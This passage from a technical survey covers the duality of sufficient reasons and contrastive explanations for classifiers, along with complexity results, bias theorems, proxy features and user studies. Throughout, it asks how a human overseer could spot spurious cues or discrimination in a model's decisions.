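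For decision trees, contrastive explanations are easier to list than sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* gives a fast method for trees with yes-or-no features. The method takes each path that ends in the other answer and lists the features that would have to change for the instance to follow that path. It then discards any list that includes every feature of a shorter list. The depth-six tree that can have 3,263,442 sufficient reasons for one decision has 32 contrastive explanations for it, one for each leaf with the other answer.

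For other models, software can use the duality to build both lists together. It keeps a list of the contrastive explanations found so far and proposes a minimal hitting set of them. A solver then checks whether the proposal is sufficient. If it is, it must be a sufficient reason, because any smaller part of it misses a known contrastive explanation. If it is not, the features outside the proposal can change the decision, and the software shrinks them to a new contrastive explanation. For the urgent scan, a run could look like this:

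| Contrastive explanations known | Proposal | Sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Empty set | No | New contrastive explanation {S, A} |
| {S, A} | {S} | Yes | Sufficient reason {S} |
| {S, A} | {A} | No | New contrastive explanation {S, B} |
| {S, A}, {S, B} | {A, B} | Yes | Sufficient reason {A, B} |

The software has no more sets to propose, because any other hitting set contains {S} or {A, B}. Both lists are now complete. If the software always proposes the smallest hitting set available, no sufficient reason is smaller than the first one it finds.

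Ignatiev and colleagues tested such a method in their 2020 paper on 17,811 decisions from six public datasets. The models were ensembles of decision trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. The software found every explanation of both kinds for every decision. The averages per decision were:

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Features in each | Contrastive explanations | Features in each | Solver calls |
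|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 88.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 15.8 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157.4 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 27.3 |
| German (credit risk) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748.2 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 75.2 |

An overseer could read every explanation of a typical decision on the Lending data. On the German data she would have to read about 59 sufficient reasons or 67 contrastive explanations for one applicant. Computing them took 17 seconds on average, so her time is a tighter limit than the computer's. These were also small models, and the researchers had cut each email in the spam data down to ten words. (The same paper includes an experiment on real and fake images of digits, in which contrastive explanations exposed a flaw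 in the fakes.)

Contrastive explanations had fewer features than sufficient reasons on all six datasets, but this is not always true. Cuartas Granada and colleagues explained the decisions of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. The features were the positions in the string, and the tests included network traffic, DNA sequences and paths through mazes. On average, a decision had 50 sufficient reasons with 11 positions each and 255 contrastive explanations with 15 positions each. About 1,000 of the maze runs reached the ten-minute limit before the lists were complete.

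When a list is too long to read, software can summarise it. Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it, and describe this as an unbiased measure of the feature's influence. The lists of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations contain the same information, but the ranking of features depends on which list the score uses. For the urgent scan, each of the three features appears in one of the two sufficient reasons and scores 0.5. If the score used contrastive explanations instead, the mark would score 1 and the other two features 0.5, so an overseer looking for the most influential feature would start with the mark.

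### The cost of finding a smallest explanation

If the overseer is going to read only one explanation, she may want the smallest. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to find one when all features are yes-or-no. They asked whether an explanation with at most k features exists, which is a standard way to measure such problems:

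| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a contrastive explanation with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this given set sufficient? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

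Sufficient reasons are harder because, by definition, confirming that a set is sufficient means ruling out a different class for every completion. A search for the smallest sufficient reason has to repeat this check for each candidate set it considers. Checking that a proposed change alters a network's decision takes only one run of the network on the altered instance.

In a decision tree, a program can work upwards from the leaves and record at each node the fewest changes needed to reach the other answer. The number at the root is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. No similarly fast method is known for finding the smallest sufficient reason. However, Barceló and colleagues found that both can be computed in polynomial time for a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The program only needs to rank the features by how strongly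 they push towards the decision.

These results describe the worst case, which the duality sometimes helps avoid. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations is a smallest sufficient reason. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it faster than they can search for the reason directly. Finding a subset-minimal explanation instead takes much less computation for both kinds, though contrastive explanations still have some advantage. According to Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 paper, the number of solver calls needed for one contrastive explanation can grow with the logarithm of the number of features. In the worst case, the known methods for finding a sufficient reason need a number of calls proportional to the number of features.

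Bassan and colleagues extended the comparison to probabilistic explanations in February 2026. They proved that finding even a subset-minimal local explanation of either kind is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. They also considered global explanations, which average the probability over all instances. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, software can find a subset-minimal global explanation of either kind in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly.

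A global sufficient reason in this sense is a list of features without values. In the strict version, where the guarantee must hold for every possible instance, the only such reason contains every feature that ever makes a difference. For the scan classifier it is {S, A, B}, so the overseer would see that the mark matters. But the fast method checks only cases in the dataset. If every marked scan in the hospital's records came with an opacity and a fever, {A, B} would determine the label in all the recorded cases, and the reason could leave out the mark.

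### Where the duality stops

The theorem covers contrasts with any other class. It fails for targeted contrasts, as Ignatiev and colleagues noted in 2020. One example is the bank that refuses low earners, sends other applicants from the north to a member of staff and accepts the rest. For a low earner in the north, the only sufficient reason for the refusal is {income}, and the only contrastive explanation targeted at acceptance is {income, address}. The minimal hitting sets of {income, address} are {income} and {address}, but {address} is not a sufficient reason for the refusal. In the other direction, the only minimal hitting set of {income} is {income}, which is not a contrastive explanation targeted at acceptance.

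The overseer can restore the duality by asking instead why the applicant was not accepted, which treats refusal and referral to staff as a single class, "not accepted". The low income alone guarantees that outcome, and so does the northern address. The sufficient reasons are therefore {income} and {address}, and their only minimal hitting set is {income, address}. So the targeted contrastive explanations correspond to the reasons why the applicant was not accepted, which differ from the reasons why the bank refused her outright.

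Probabilistic explanations cause a deeper problem. Fixing more features can lower the probability of the original class, which makes Fact 2 in the proof false. For the urgent scan with an opacity, a fever and no mark, either symptom alone was enough at a threshold of 0.7, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}. The natural probabilistic counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose release brings the probability below 0.7. Releasing either the opacity or the fever alone lowers it to 0.5, so the contrastive sets are also {A} and {B}. But the only minimal hitting set of {A} and {B} is {A, B}. The sufficient set {A} and the contrastive set {B} are both correct, yet they share no feature.

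Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, recovered the duality by changing what the probability measures. They call a set X sufficient if

Pr( f(z) ≠ f(v) and zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≤ ε,

where z is a random instance and ε is a small tolerance. Fixing more features can only lower this probability, so fact 2 holds again and the rest of the proof goes through. Setting ε = 0 gives the original theorem, provided that every instance has some chance of coming up.

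The guarantee is weaker, though, because a set can pass simply because few instances match it, even if most of those get a different class. In Izza and colleagues' tests on decision trees, this happened with a dataset of network connections, where the explanations at ε = 0.05 held on average for only 39% of the matching instances. An overseer who read one of them as "connections like this usually get this label" would have been wrong more often than not.

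Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, kept the usual conditional probability and gave up guaranteed minimality instead. Their software stops when it cannot drop any single feature, even if it could drop two at once. They cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of the feature sets found this way were subset-minimal. This approach makes short probabilistic reasons practical to compute but does not restore the duality.

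Even where the theorem holds in full, it concerns complete lists, and an overseer often sees only one entry. Suppose the software shows her only the sufficient reason {A, B} for the scan with all three features. She can infer that every contrastive explanation includes the opacity or the fever, but not whether any of them includes the mark. Under the sound rule they would be {A} and {B}, and under the faulty rule they are {S, A} and {S, B}. Either contrastive explanation from the faulty rule would have shown her the mark. Sufficient reasons do better on the healthy patient's routine scan, because both of them, {S, A} and {S, B}, include the absence of the mark, while one of the two contrastive explanations, {A, B}, leaves it out.

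## Which spurious rules each kind is bound to reveal

Whether a single explanation shows an overseer the scanner's mark depends on both the kind of explanation and the scan she picks. In this table, (1, 0, 0) stands for a scan with the mark (S) but no opacity (A) or fever (B), and the classifier is still S ∨ (A ∧ B).

| Scan (S, A, B) | Label | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Which kind always includes S? |
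|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Urgent | {S}, {A, B} | {S, A}, {S, B} | Contrastive only |
| (0, 0, 0) | Routine | {S, A}, {S, B} | {S}, {A, B} | Sufficient only |
| (1, 0, 0) | Urgent | {S} | {S} | Both |
| (0, 1, 1) | Urgent | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | Neither ever includes it |

Neither kind of explanation is safer for every scan. Neither can reveal this fault on the scan (0, 1, 1), because the classifier labels that scan urgent on sound grounds alone.

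The table omits the four scans with only one symptom. If such a scan is marked, {S} is its only explanation of either kind. If it is unmarked, it has a single sufficient reason, which includes S, and two contrastive explanations, only one of which includes S. Of all eight possible scans, a sufficient reason is therefore certain to include S on six, and a contrastive explanation on four.

That count gives all eight scans equal weight, but they aren't equally common. A spurious cue is correlated with the right answer in the training data, so nearly all the marked scans in the hospital's records would come from patients with both an opacity and a fever. Only contrastive explanations are certain to include the mark for those scans, while only sufficient reasons are certain to include it for routine scans. An overseer reviewing why marked patients were moved up the queue should therefore ask for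 contrastive explanations, and one reviewing why other patients had to wait should ask for sufficient reasons.

### When a cue has to appear

The table illustrates two general rules:

- If a cue is enough by itself for the decision, it appears in every contrastive explanation.
- If changing the cue alone would alter the decision, it appears in every sufficient reason.

Both follow from the duality theorem, and so do their converses. In all other cases, a single explanation may leave the cue out.

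The rules extend to groups of cues. Suppose that the scanner leaves two marks, S and T, and that the classifier is (S ∧ T) ∨ (A ∧ B). If a scan has all four features, the two marks together are enough for the classifier's decision, but neither is enough alone. Every contrastive explanation includes at least one of the marks, though the overseer may see only one. The sufficient reason {A, B} still includes neither.

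A cue that only contributes to a score is harder to catch. Suppose a classifier marks a scan urgent if it has at least five of ten warning signs, and one of the ten is really a scanner's mark. For a patient with all ten, any five signs form a sufficient reason and any six form a contrastive explanation. Half of the 252 sufficient reasons include the mark, as do 60% of the 210 contrastive explanations.

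A feature that is certain to appear in an explanation may also be a good basis for the decision. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a pregnancy classifier with the same logical form as the scan classifier. It classifies a woman as pregnant if her scan is positive or if her blood and urine tests are both positive. If all three tests are positive, the explanations have the same structure as those for (1, 1, 1) under the scan classifier, but the feature that is enough by itself, the positive scan, is sound medical evidence.

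### How the software chooses an explanation

If a decision has several explanations, the software needs a rule for choosing which to display. The choice affects whether the overseer sees the mark in two of the cases above:

| Rule for choosing | Sufficient reason for (1, 1, 1) | Contrastive explanation for (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | {S} half the time | {S} half the time |
| Smallest | {S} | {S} |
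| Most plausible to a doctor | {A, B} | {A, B} |

Every contrastive explanation for (1, 1, 1) and every sufficient reason for (0, 0, 0) includes the mark, so the mark appears regardless of how the explanation is chosen.

Random choice has the advantage that the overseer can repeat it. In the example with ten warning signs, ten independent draws from the sufficient reasons would all miss the mark only about once in a thousand attempts. Giving every reason an equal chance of being drawn requires a complete list or a special sampling method. Running the deletion procedure in random orders is easier, but it doesn't generally make the reasons equally likely.

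Choosing the smallest explanation works here because the spurious rule is shorter than the sound one. Neural networks tend to learn whichever cue is simplest to fit, which gives some reason to hope that spurious rules are often shorter. But a cue that is simple to fit can still involve many features, as a mark made of hundreds of pixels does.

When features have many possible values, which change counts as "smallest" also depends on how the software measures distance. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of Kenji, whom a model rejects for a job. By the chosen measure, the smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to contest the decision because of the role of race, even though that change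 isn't the smallest, since any measure of similarity is open to dispute. An overseer has at least as much reason to look beyond the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues considered the closest altered instance ideal in theory but thought a diverse set would often be more informative.

Choosing the most plausible explanation is the worst rule for finding spurious cues. A doctor expects an opacity and a fever to matter, so an explanation that mentions only those will seem right to her. Software that scores plausibility from past cases has the same weakness, since the hospital's records may contain no marked scan of a healthy patient.

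A better approach may be to choose explanations that apply to many cases. In the experiments in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), a single image had thousands of contrastive explanations. Yet for most of the behaviours studied, a set of ten or fewer included at least one explanation for every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones.

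For the scan classifier, {S} is a contrastive explanation of six of the eight possible scans, including every routine one, whereas {A, B} explains only the healthy patient's. A tool that displayed the most widely applicable explanation first would therefore show the mark first. It would do so even if the hospital had never recorded a marked scan without both symptoms, as long as the software could still consider such scans as alterations. But a spurious rule that affected only a few patients would appear far down the list.

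Huang and Grote propose letting affected people choose for themselves, by asking the system several "what if this had been different?" questions. They accept that the number of questions may have to be limited, because enough answers could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. They add that people may not know what to ask, and suggest that case workers could help. An overseer inside the organisation may not face a limit on questions, but she still has to think of the right one.

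An explainer who can choose among several true explanations can choose one that looks harmless. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this gives decision makers a largely unanticipated power.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

The same reasoning applies to protected features such as race. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it, and they call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. They prove two theorems:

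- A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for some decision contains a protected feature.

To prove the first theorem, let F be the set of all features and P the set of protected ones. By definition, the decision is biased exactly when the unprotected features, F \ P, are not sufficient for it. If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, it lies inside F \ P, so F \ P is sufficient and the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if F \ P is sufficient, removing its superfluous features leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

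Equivalently, by duality, a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive explanations consists only of protected features. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, then the set P of protected features is a hitting set of the sufficient reasons, so it contains a minimal hitting set, which is a contrastive explanation. Conversely, if a contrastive explanation contains only protected features, changing those features can alter the decision.

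One half of the second theorem follows from the first. If a classifier is biased, it makes a biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

For the other half, suppose that the decision on an instance v has a sufficient reason X that contains some protected features, and call them Q. Because X is minimal, X \ Q is not sufficient, so there is an instance u that agrees with v on X \ Q but gets a different class. Changing only the features in Q from their values in u to their values in v gives an instance w. This instance agrees with v on all of X, so it gets the same class as v. Therefore u and w differ only in protected features but get different classes, so the decisions on both are biased.

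Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the theorems with a college that admits applicants with good grades (G) if they also passed the entrance exam (E), are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R):

G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R).

A college admits Bob, who is male (M), has good grades (G) and comes from a rich hometown (R), but failed the exam. Sex and hometown are protected features. The sufficient reasons for admitting him are {G, M} and {G, R}. The decision is biased because each reason contains a protected feature, although no protected feature appears in both. The contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}. Changing only Bob's sex or only his hometown would make no difference, but changing both would get him rejected.

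Lisa also has good grades and a rich hometown, and she passed the exam. The sufficient reasons for admitting her are {G, E} and {G, R}. The first contains no protected feature, so the decision is unbiased, because the college would admit anyone with her grades and exam result. But the second includes her hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased. The proof of the theorem also shows how to find the people the classifier treats unfairly. Grades alone don't guarantee admission, because the college rejects Nancy, a woman with good grades who failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown. The college admits Heather, who differs from Nancy only in coming from a rich hometown.

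An overseer who sees just one explanation can draw these conclusions:

| Explanation she sees | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Sufficient reason with no protected feature | The decision is unbiased |
| Sufficient reason with a protected feature | The classifier is biased, but this decision may not be |
| Contrastive explanation with no protected feature | Nothing about bias |
| Contrastive explanation with protected and unprotected features | The classifier is biased, but this decision may not be |
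| Contrastive explanation with only protected features | The decision is biased, and so is the classifier |

A sufficient reason can show that a decision was unbiased, but a contrastive explanation can't. Bob's contrastive explanation {G} shows no sign of bias, and a tool that displayed the smallest contrastive explanation would choose it. But a contrastive explanation such as {M, R} proves that this particular decision was biased, whereas a single sufficient reason can prove bias only in the classifier as a whole.

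Being able to clear a decision is especially useful when there are several protected features. Huang and Grote describe a rejected applicant who would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination by checking such statements separately, someone would have to check every combination of protected features, and ten yes-or-no features have 1,023. A single sufficient reason with no protected feature shows that none of these changes would have altered the decision.

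Neither theorem shows how many people a bias affects. Nancy and Heather might be the only such pair among thousands of applicants. Huang and Grote also argue that one counterfactual about race can justify contesting an individual decision, but it doesn't show that the model discriminates against a group as a whole. Conversely, a model can perform similarly across groups and still treat one person differently because of race.

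### Reasons that hold for every input

An overseer who relies on local explanations may happen to pick only cases like (0, 1, 1). Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define global versions, which don't depend on her choice of case. A set X is a global sufficient reason if the features in X always determine the class:

for all x and z in D₁ × … × Dₙ, if xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(z).

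A set of features that determines the class of every instance must contain every feature that ever makes a difference. If a feature makes a difference, there are two instances that differ only in that feature and get different classes. A set that leaves the feature out has the same values for both instances, so it can't determine their classes.

The features that make a difference to the class are also enough to determine it. If two instances agree on all of these features, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time. No step changes the class, so the two instances have the same class. These features therefore form the only minimal global sufficient reason, and a deletion procedure will find it regardless of the order in which it tries the features.

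For the scan classifier, this set is {S, A, B}, which does not distinguish the mark from the fever. Bassan and colleagues (2026) note that a strict global sufficient reason often includes nearly all the features, which makes it less informative.

An overseer can learn more from the features missing from a global sufficient reason, because those never affect any decision. A classifier is unbiased exactly when its unprotected features form a global sufficient reason, and software can test this for all decisions at once. In Bassan and colleagues' analysis, the test takes polynomial time for decision trees but is coNP-complete for neural networks. Finding a network's smallest global sufficient reason takes about as many such tests as there are features, so it is easier than finding the smallest local one. For perceptrons, the local problem is easier, since it takes polynomial time while the global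 one is coNP-complete.

A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed, in every instance, to alter the decision without changing any other feature. The scan classifier has two minimal ones, {S, A} and {S, B}. Both include the mark, because a marked scan stays urgent however the other features change. Here too, a cue that only contributes to a score isn't guaranteed to be included. In the example with ten warning signs, any six signs form a global contrastive reason, so an overseer could be shown a reason that omits the mark.

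### Proxies and missing features

These theorems take the list of protected features as given. If the compliance officer at the bank lists ethnic origin but not the applicant's address, a rule that uses the address can pass every test for bias. Huang and Grote discuss a similar difficulty in the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The software that screened him used personality test results. He could have learned from a contrastive explanation that a better result would have got him an interview. To show discrimination, he would also have had to establish that his illness had lowered the result and that it had little or no bearing on how well he could do the job.

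A rule can discriminate by sex without using sex as an input. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a company that lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. Women who give birth must take both periods of leave, and part-time men are not allowed to take both. As a result, only men can qualify to work from home among part-time employees.

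A woman might work part-time and have taken leave both before and after the birth. If the software ignores the leave policy, the only sufficient reason for refusing her is the combination of these facts. Neither that reason nor the contrastive explanations include her sex. The overseer also can't find a man in the same position whom the company treats better, because no part-time man can have taken both periods of leave.

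Cooper and Bousdira address this by treating the policy as a constraint and then comparing reasons by coverage, as Cooper and Amgoud proposed. "Part-time and female" covers every part-time woman, while the reason about leave covers only those who took leave. The broader reason therefore replaces the narrower one and reveals the discrimination. In the hospital, the same comparison hid the mark because the constraint came from a coincidence in the records, not a real policy.

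Ignoring real constraints can also cause false alarms. Cooper and Bousdira describe a bonus rule that a computer learned as "male and met the goals, or female and met the goals". The rule seems to depend on sex if "male" and "female" are treated as separate features, but it depends only on the goals if every employee is recorded as exactly one of the two. Cooper and Bousdira prove that the main tests of a classifier's fairness agree when no constraint connects protected features with unprotected ones. In that case, if changing protected features never alters a decision, no sufficient reason that survives the comparison contains a protected feature.

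A spurious cue may also be missing from the list of features. Suppose the software explains scans only in terms of opacity and fever, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For an unmarked scan, the classifier behaves like the sound rule "A and B", and its explanations look faultless. For a marked scan, every combination of opacity and fever gives "urgent", so the only sufficient reason is the empty set and there is no contrastive explanation. An overseer should treat that as an alarm, because it means that nothing on her list affects that scan's label.

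Using every pixel of an image as a feature avoids such gaps, but the overseer then has to work out what the pixels mean. Darwiche describes a neural network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in 256-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. For one image it correctly read as a 0, a sufficient reason consisted of three white pixels. The network would have given the same answer whatever the other 253 pixels were. Three pixels are clearly a poor reason to read a digit as a 0. But if an overseer saw three pixels from the corner of a chest scan, she might not realise that they belonged to a scanner's mark.

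## Experiments with people

Only experiments can show how often people notice a bad reason in an explanation and object, and such experiments are scarce. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations compared competing methods by testing them on people.

Participants in most existing experiments had to predict a system's output, judge its fairness, learn how to get good results from it or work out why it had failed. They did not have to find a bad rule.

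### Predicting what the system will do

Someone who understands a classifier's rule should be able to predict its decisions on new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used such predictions to test anchors, their probabilistic version of sufficient reasons. Their participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students worked with two models, one predicting people's income and the other whether released prisoners would be rearrested.

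For each model, a student looked at ten predictions without explanations and then tried to predict the model's output for ten new people. The student did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. The explanations for one model were anchors, and those for the other came from LIME, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

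| Explanations seen | Income: % answered | % of answers correct | Rearrest: % answered | % of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| One from LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 98.1 |
| One anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Two anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 45.4 | 95.8 |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong, but they answered less often. After one explanation of the income model, they correctly predicted about 43% of all cases, compared with about 61% for students who had seen a LIME explanation. The advantage of an anchor was that students could tell which cases it covered. Students with anchors were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data instead of 28.5.

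Knowing which cases an explanation covers would also help an overseer, because once she has found a bad reason she can tell who else it affects. But nobody asked these students whether the model's reasons were acceptable, and none of them saw a contrastive explanation.

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared what they call counterfactual and causal explanations. They showed 127 people an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person has a full stomach. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read a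 causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then made 40 more predictions without any help.

Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. The gains were small, and guessing between the two answers would be right about half the time.

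In formal terms, both groups in the experiment saw the same one-feature contrastive explanation, and the counterfactual group also saw a value that would have changed the app's answer. Warren and colleagues chose only cases in which changing one feature would reverse the answer, and both explanations named that feature. The experiment therefore did not compare contrastive explanations with sufficient reasons. "Because he drank four units" is not a sufficient reason, since a much heavier man could drink four units and stay under the limit. A sufficient reason would have to add John's weight and whatever else was needed to guarantee the result.

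The counterfactual group, which saw that extra value, was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group (27.8 against 22.8 on a summed rating scale) and trusted the app more (26.2 against 20.2), but was not significantly better at predicting the answers. Liking an explanation is therefore poor evidence of understanding the system.

Participants predicted more accurately when the experimenters told them to consider sex or stomach fullness, which have two values each, than when they had to consider units, weight or time. They also improved on the two-valued features in the second round, whichever explanations they had read. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer, because a scanner's mark also has two values, present or absent.

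Two other experiments also give little reason to expect contrastive explanations to do better on this kind of task. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami gave separate groups "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" explanations of a system. According to Delaney and colleagues, every type improved performance over no explanation, but "why not" did no better than the others. These labels describe the question an explanation answers, so we can't tell from them whether the features it lists were sufficient or minimal.

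The other experiment, which Warren and colleagues describe, used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Contrastive explanations in the form of rules helped people identify the feature that decided the app's advice, and made them feel that they understood it. But these people could predict the app's advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. The explanations are promising for oversight because an overseer needs to identify the decisive feature, but the tendency to follow wrong advice is worrying because she also has to be willing to overrule the system.

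### Judging whether a decision is fair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to an overseer's. They recruited 160 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and asked them to judge software that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The software was a simple statistical model (logistic regression) trained on records from Broward County, Florida. Its inputs were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, the number of earlier convictions, and whether the defendant had any juvenile convictions.

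The researchers made two versions of the model. In the version trained on the raw data, being African American raised the predicted risk. For the other version, they first altered the training data to reduce this bias, which brought the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant saw one version, with one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | What it told participants |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending, as a row of plus or minus signs |
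| Demographic | For each feature value, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which change to a single feature would have reversed this prediction |
| Case-based | The share of identical past cases that had the predicted outcome |

The first two styles are global, because they describe the whole model or its training data, and the other two are local. The two versions and four styles made eight groups of about 20 people each.

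Every participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the software's prediction and the explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software made the prediction fairly.

On average, participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the altered one, and race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. The gap in ratings between race-dependent and other predictions was wider with the local styles than with the global ones, and widest when people read sensitivity explanations of the raw-data model. The size of this gap differed significantly between the sensitivity and influence styles (p = 0.02), but only marginally between the sensitivity and demographic styles (p = 0.07).

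Dodge and colleagues expected the sensitivity style to be especially good at exposing race-dependent predictions with the biased version of the model. This would appear as a three-way interaction between the style of explanation, the version of the model and whether the prediction depended on race, but their first analysis showed no sign of one (F(3, 152) = 0.54, p = 0.66).

The interaction became significant (F(3, 144) = 2.96, p = 0.03) once the analysis accounted for what participants already thought about using race to predict crime and about using machine learning to make decisions. The sensitivity style lowered ratings of race-dependent predictions among participants who considered using race unfair. The other 33.1% thought using race was fair or had no firm view. They did not object to such explanations and rated the biased version no lower than the altered one.

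This finding is plausible, since an explanation that mentions race can alarm only people who think race shouldn't count. But the statistical evidence is not strong. The groups were small, and the researchers reached their final analysis by removing non-significant terms from a complicated model, which can turn up patterns that are due to chance. A larger experiment with this analysis specified in advance would be more convincing.

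Each sensitivity explanation is a contrastive explanation in the formal sense, with a single feature. If changing race alone would reverse a prediction, race must also appear in every sufficient reason for it. A group that read sufficient reasons would therefore have seen race mentioned for the same defendants, though probably alongside other features. Dodge and colleagues had no such group, so their results can't show whether those readers would have objected as often.

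One participant's comment shows how a contrastive explanation can falsely reassure people. This person, who was using the biased version of the model with sensitivity explanations, wrote that the rationale for one prediction was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair", even though this version also used race.

The experiment also made bias easier to find than it would be in practice. The researchers found 23 cases in which race alone decided the prediction and 992 in which it didn't, and they deliberately showed everyone two of the 23. An overseer who picked six cases at random would have only about a one in eight chance of seeing any of the 23.

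### Learning how a system behaves

An overseer who doesn't know what to look for has to work out the rule from many cases. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, studied a similar kind of learning with a computer game. In each of 12 rounds, their 161 participants fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six of each of five plants. A model then calculated how much the pack would grow or shrink. Only two of the plants mattered. More of the first (up to five) made the pack grow faster, but only if the player also chose one or two of the second.

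After every second round, most players saw slightly altered versions of their own choices. One group saw versions that would have given a better result, another saw versions that would have given a worse one, and a third saw both. A control group saw only a summary of its past choices.

The players who saw better choices were ahead of the control group from the fourth round, and of the other two groups by the eighth. Those who saw both better and worse choices beat the control group in the last five rounds. The players who saw only worse choices did no better than the control group, so a contrastive explanation may be useless for a task if it makes the wrong comparison.

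After the game, the researchers asked which plants had mattered, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know. Players who saw better choices averaged 6.6 correct judgements out of ten, the control group 6.7, those who saw both kinds 6.0, and those who saw only worse choices 5.2. Only the difference between the players who saw better choices and those who saw only worse ones was significant. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that the control group's score is too high, because many of its members answered "I don't know" and the analysis left those answers out. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that contrastive explanations helped people say which features the model used, although they clearly helped people get good results from it.

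The game's explanations only loosely match the formal definition of a contrastive explanation. Each was one altered version of the player's choice, which the software kept close to the original without checking that every change was needed. The model also predicted a growth rate, so there was no class for the changes to reverse. The game did not show players any sufficient reasons.

### Finding out what went wrong

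In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked people to diagnose failures. Their software explains the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error, in this case a simulated car on a motorway. When the car crashes, the software looks for a small change to the car's last few actions that would have prevented the crash.

The 60 participants first studied ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action responsible and say how to avoid the crash.

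The fuller explanations made little difference. The first group identified the right action in 42.6% of cases and the second in 42.2%. The first group found a way to avoid the crash in 17.0% of cases and the second in 18.5%. Each group had 30 people answering nine usable questions, so the gap in identifying the action is one answer out of 270. An experiment of this size could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

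The group with the fuller explanations still felt more confident that it understood the car's behaviour, and rated its explanations as more useful and detailed. Gajcin and Dusparic note that Celar and Byrne found similar false confidence in 2023, when people used counterfactual explanations to predict a system's decisions. An overseer who is more confident but no better at finding faults is worse off, because she has less reason to look further.

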